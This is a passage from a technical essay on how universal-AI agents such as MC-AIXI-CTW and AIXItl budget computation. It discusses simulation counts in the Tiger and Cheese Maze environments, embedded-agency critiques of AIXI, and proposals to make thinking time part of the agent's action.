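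The published curve of score against simulations doesn't show whether 500 would be enough, because Veness and colleagues don't give the formula they used to rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. If 0 stood for the worst possible reward and 1 for the best, the scores of 1.12 and 0.022 would differ by only a hundredth of the scale.

The flat planner gives a rough answer, since it scored almost the same as ρUCT on Tiger. The estimates below assume that the flat planner knows the rules, divides its simulations equally among the three actions, and has normally distributed errors in its averages.

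| Simulations | Time per action | Estimated reward per cycle | Estimated reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.21 s | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 s | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 2,500 | 1.06 s | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 2.12 s | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 4.24 s | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.08 | 0.10 |

By this estimate, 500 simulations are too few. After a single report the agent would open a door about 31 per cent of the time and would lose points overall. But in ten hours, a budget of 2,500 simulations would allow 34,000 actions and collect nearly 20,000 points, more than five times as many as a budget of 25,000, which would allow 3,400 actions and collect about 3,700 points. ρUCT concentrates its simulations on promising actions and has to learn its model, so its best budget could be somewhat different.

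The best number of simulations per cycle depends on whether the agent's lifetime is limited in cycles or in time. An agent with 5,000 cycles should use 25,000 simulations, while an agent with ten hours should use far fewer. AIXI's objective sums rewards over cycles, so it fits only a limit on cycles. Even if the objective were defined over seconds, MC-AIXI-CTW could not switch to 2,500 simulations by itself.

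### A planner that expects to be perfect later

As the number of simulations grows, ρUCT's estimates approach the value of taking an action and then choosing optimally in every later cycle. But the agent will actually make the later choices using κ simulations each or, while it is learning, sometimes at random.

Suppose a mouse can take a safe route worth 6 points or a risky one that earns 10 if the next five moves are all correct and nothing otherwise. Exact planning picks the risky route. If the mouse gets each move right with probability 0.9, the risky route is worth only 5.9 points on average, so the safe one is better. Random exploration makes the gap much larger. After 5,000 cycles in the Cheese Maze, 61 per cent of moves are random, and a random move is correct one time in four. Even if every other move were correct, the risky route would be worth about 0.5 points.

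With few simulations, the error is in the opposite direction. The estimates are too low because the random rollouts earn much less than the real agent would. In Tiger, four random cycles average −121 points, while four cycles of good play average about 4. At some intermediate number of simulations, the estimates might match what the real agent would earn, but only by coincidence.

The learnt model could evaluate the real agent correctly, because the bound on the model's errors holds for every policy, including that of a program that runs 500 simulations with a fixed random seed. But computing the value of the agent's policy is difficult, because for each later cycle of each simulation, the planner would have to run the search that the agent would run at that point. In the Cheese Maze, that would add 500 × 7 × 500 = 1.75 million simulations per move, which would take about half an hour instead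 of half a second. The inner searches would still assume perfect choices after their own first move. Self-AIXI avoids the nested searches by learning to predict its own later actions.

### AIXI as a standard

Hutter leaves computation out of the theory, which also makes the travelling salesman problem easy. The task is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, and an agent that knows the distances gives the exact answer in its first cycle. Hutter calls this "unacceptable from a performance perspective". He claims that AIXI reduces the problem of artificial intelligence to computational questions, which he accepts are very hard.

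Veness and colleagues take the same view, comparing AIXI with the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best choice against the worst case without explaining how to compute it. MC-AIXI-CTW is good evidence that such a definition can guide the design of practical programs, because its design follows AIXI's equation closely. *From AGI to ASI* gives the theory a similar role, as the well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

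But a standard for unlimited computation may be a poor guide to using a limited amount. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Quinn accepts that predicting as AIXI does and then maximising expected utility is the ideal policy with infinite computing power, but urges caution about extending this to finite computers. The owner of even an unimaginably large computer has to specify its size and then work within that limit. One could reply that a computer large enough to simulate whole universes would behave like the ideal in practice.

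That reply does not help when the budget is 500 simulations. With so few simulations, bringing a program closer to AIXI can make it perform worse. For example, extending the search horizon to 5,000 cycles would hurt performance in the Cheese Maze.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that even with unlimited computation, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed in every sequence prediction task unless we make further assumptions about the universal machine.

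### AIXItl and a time limit from outside

Hutter also defined a version of AIXI with limited computation, called AIXItl. Its designer chooses a maximum program length $l$, a maximum number of computing steps $t$ per program and cycle, and a maximum proof length $l_P$. The agent then works as follows:

1. Before its first cycle, it goes through every bit string of length $l_P$ and keeps those that prove that some program never overestimates its own expected reward.
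2. It discards any of these programs longer than $l$.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. If a program misses the deadline, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate to zero.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that the winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate of any program that is within the limits and has such a proof. The estimates cannot exceed the true expected reward under AIXI's mixture, so a high estimate guarantees a high expected reward under that mixture. ρUCT has no comparable guarantee for a finite amount of computation.

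AIXItl's computation time makes it unusable. Each cycle takes time of order $2^l\,t$. With programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps for each, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years per cycle. The preparation takes time of order $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$, which is typically much longer. Hutter adds that AIXItl will overlook a program that acts well but takes too long to justify a high estimate.

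AIXItl's time limit is part of the agent's definition, but it plays the same role as the simulation budget of MC-AIXI-CTW. The designer sets it, the environment does not change while the agent computes, and the agent gains nothing by finishing early. A program can divide its $t$ steps among calculations in any way and can continue a calculation in the next cycle. It cannot get extra steps for a hard decision, and if it needs $t+1$ steps to produce an excellent action, AIXItl treats that action as worthless.

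### Putting the agent inside the world

Some researchers think the mistake is separating the agent from its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare AIXI to someone playing a video game who can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so it can't store a complete model of that world, which would have to include the agent.

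Demski and Garrabrant anticipate the reply that AIXI is an abstract model and nobody needs to run it. They largely agree, and say their own questions are theoretical too. But they object that an embedded agent faces problems of a different kind, which a closer approximation to AIXI would not solve.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. It doesn't arise in standard Bayesian theory, where the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, but it arises in every search MC-AIXI-CTW runs. The program's learnt model and horizon determine the exact value of each action, but the program has to estimate that value from samples. The visit counts in the search tree roughly indicate how reliable each estimate is.

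Including the agent's actions in the model doesn't by itself account for computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, which uses a single mixture to predict its own actions and its percepts. They consider an environment in which each percept copies the agent's last action. For some action sequences, the mixture never becomes permanently confident of this rule. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

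Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed in 2015. It can reason about environments that contain agents as powerful as itself, using a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. But Wyeth and Hutter regard its unlimited computation as a serious weakness, and *Embedded Agency* makes the same criticism.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this work with agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, including themselves and how they learn. Such an agent could in principle consider a universe containing a program that runs 500 simulations per action, and learn to expect that program's mistakes. It would still need an action that changes the number of simulations to do anything about them.

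In Orseau and Ring's framework, time by definition passes in the environment while the agent thinks. In the framework's most extreme version, the agent is a set of bits on the environment's tape. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) similarly describes the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent.

This solves the problem of the missing clock, but it gives much less guidance on how to act. *Embedded Agency* objects that Orseau and Ring rely on a superintelligent designer who picks the best agent from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theory is useful at all, because it assumes so little.

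### Making thinking time an action

A less drastic repair would keep the existing theory and let the agent choose its own budget. In Tiger, each action could include the number of simulations for the next search (500, 2,500 or 25,000), and the environment could subtract points for the time that search takes. This fits the definition of an environment, because the budget is now part of the action. The agent would have nine actions instead of three, which would raise the number of five-cycle action sequences from 243 to 59,049. Somebody would also have to decide how many points to subtract per second.

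The bigger problem is that an exact planner would always choose the smallest budget. Expectimax computes values as if the next cycle's choice will be perfect whatever the budget, so a longer search can only lower the computed value. The agent would choose 500 simulations and, by the estimates above, lose points.

To estimate the benefit of a longer search, the agent has to predict how its own choices depend on the budget. Self-AIXI's policy mixture could learn this if the history recorded each budget. A model-free agent such as AIQI could learn it from real rewards, as the gate in Muppidi and colleagues' planner does.

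Learning from rewards would be slow in Tiger, where luck strongly affects the score. The estimated averages for 2,500 and 5,000 simulations differ by 0.28 points per cycle. If rewards vary about as much as they do in good play, the agent would need around 10,000 cycles at each budget for this difference to reach twice its standard error. At the speeds above, that would take almost nine hours.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a way to account for such work. Sunehag points out that AIXI's ideal policy ignores the agent's own computation, and therefore also the work saved by reusing results. In the proposed framework, an agent's work includes reading observations, choosing which computations to run, storing their results and updating its beliefs. The framework compares agents by their "grasp", the performance they can reach at each work budget with a fixed amount of outside information.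 The Tiger estimates are a simple profile of this kind for a single problem. The nine hours spent comparing budgets would also count as work, and an agent that runs for only ten hours would do better to guess a budget.
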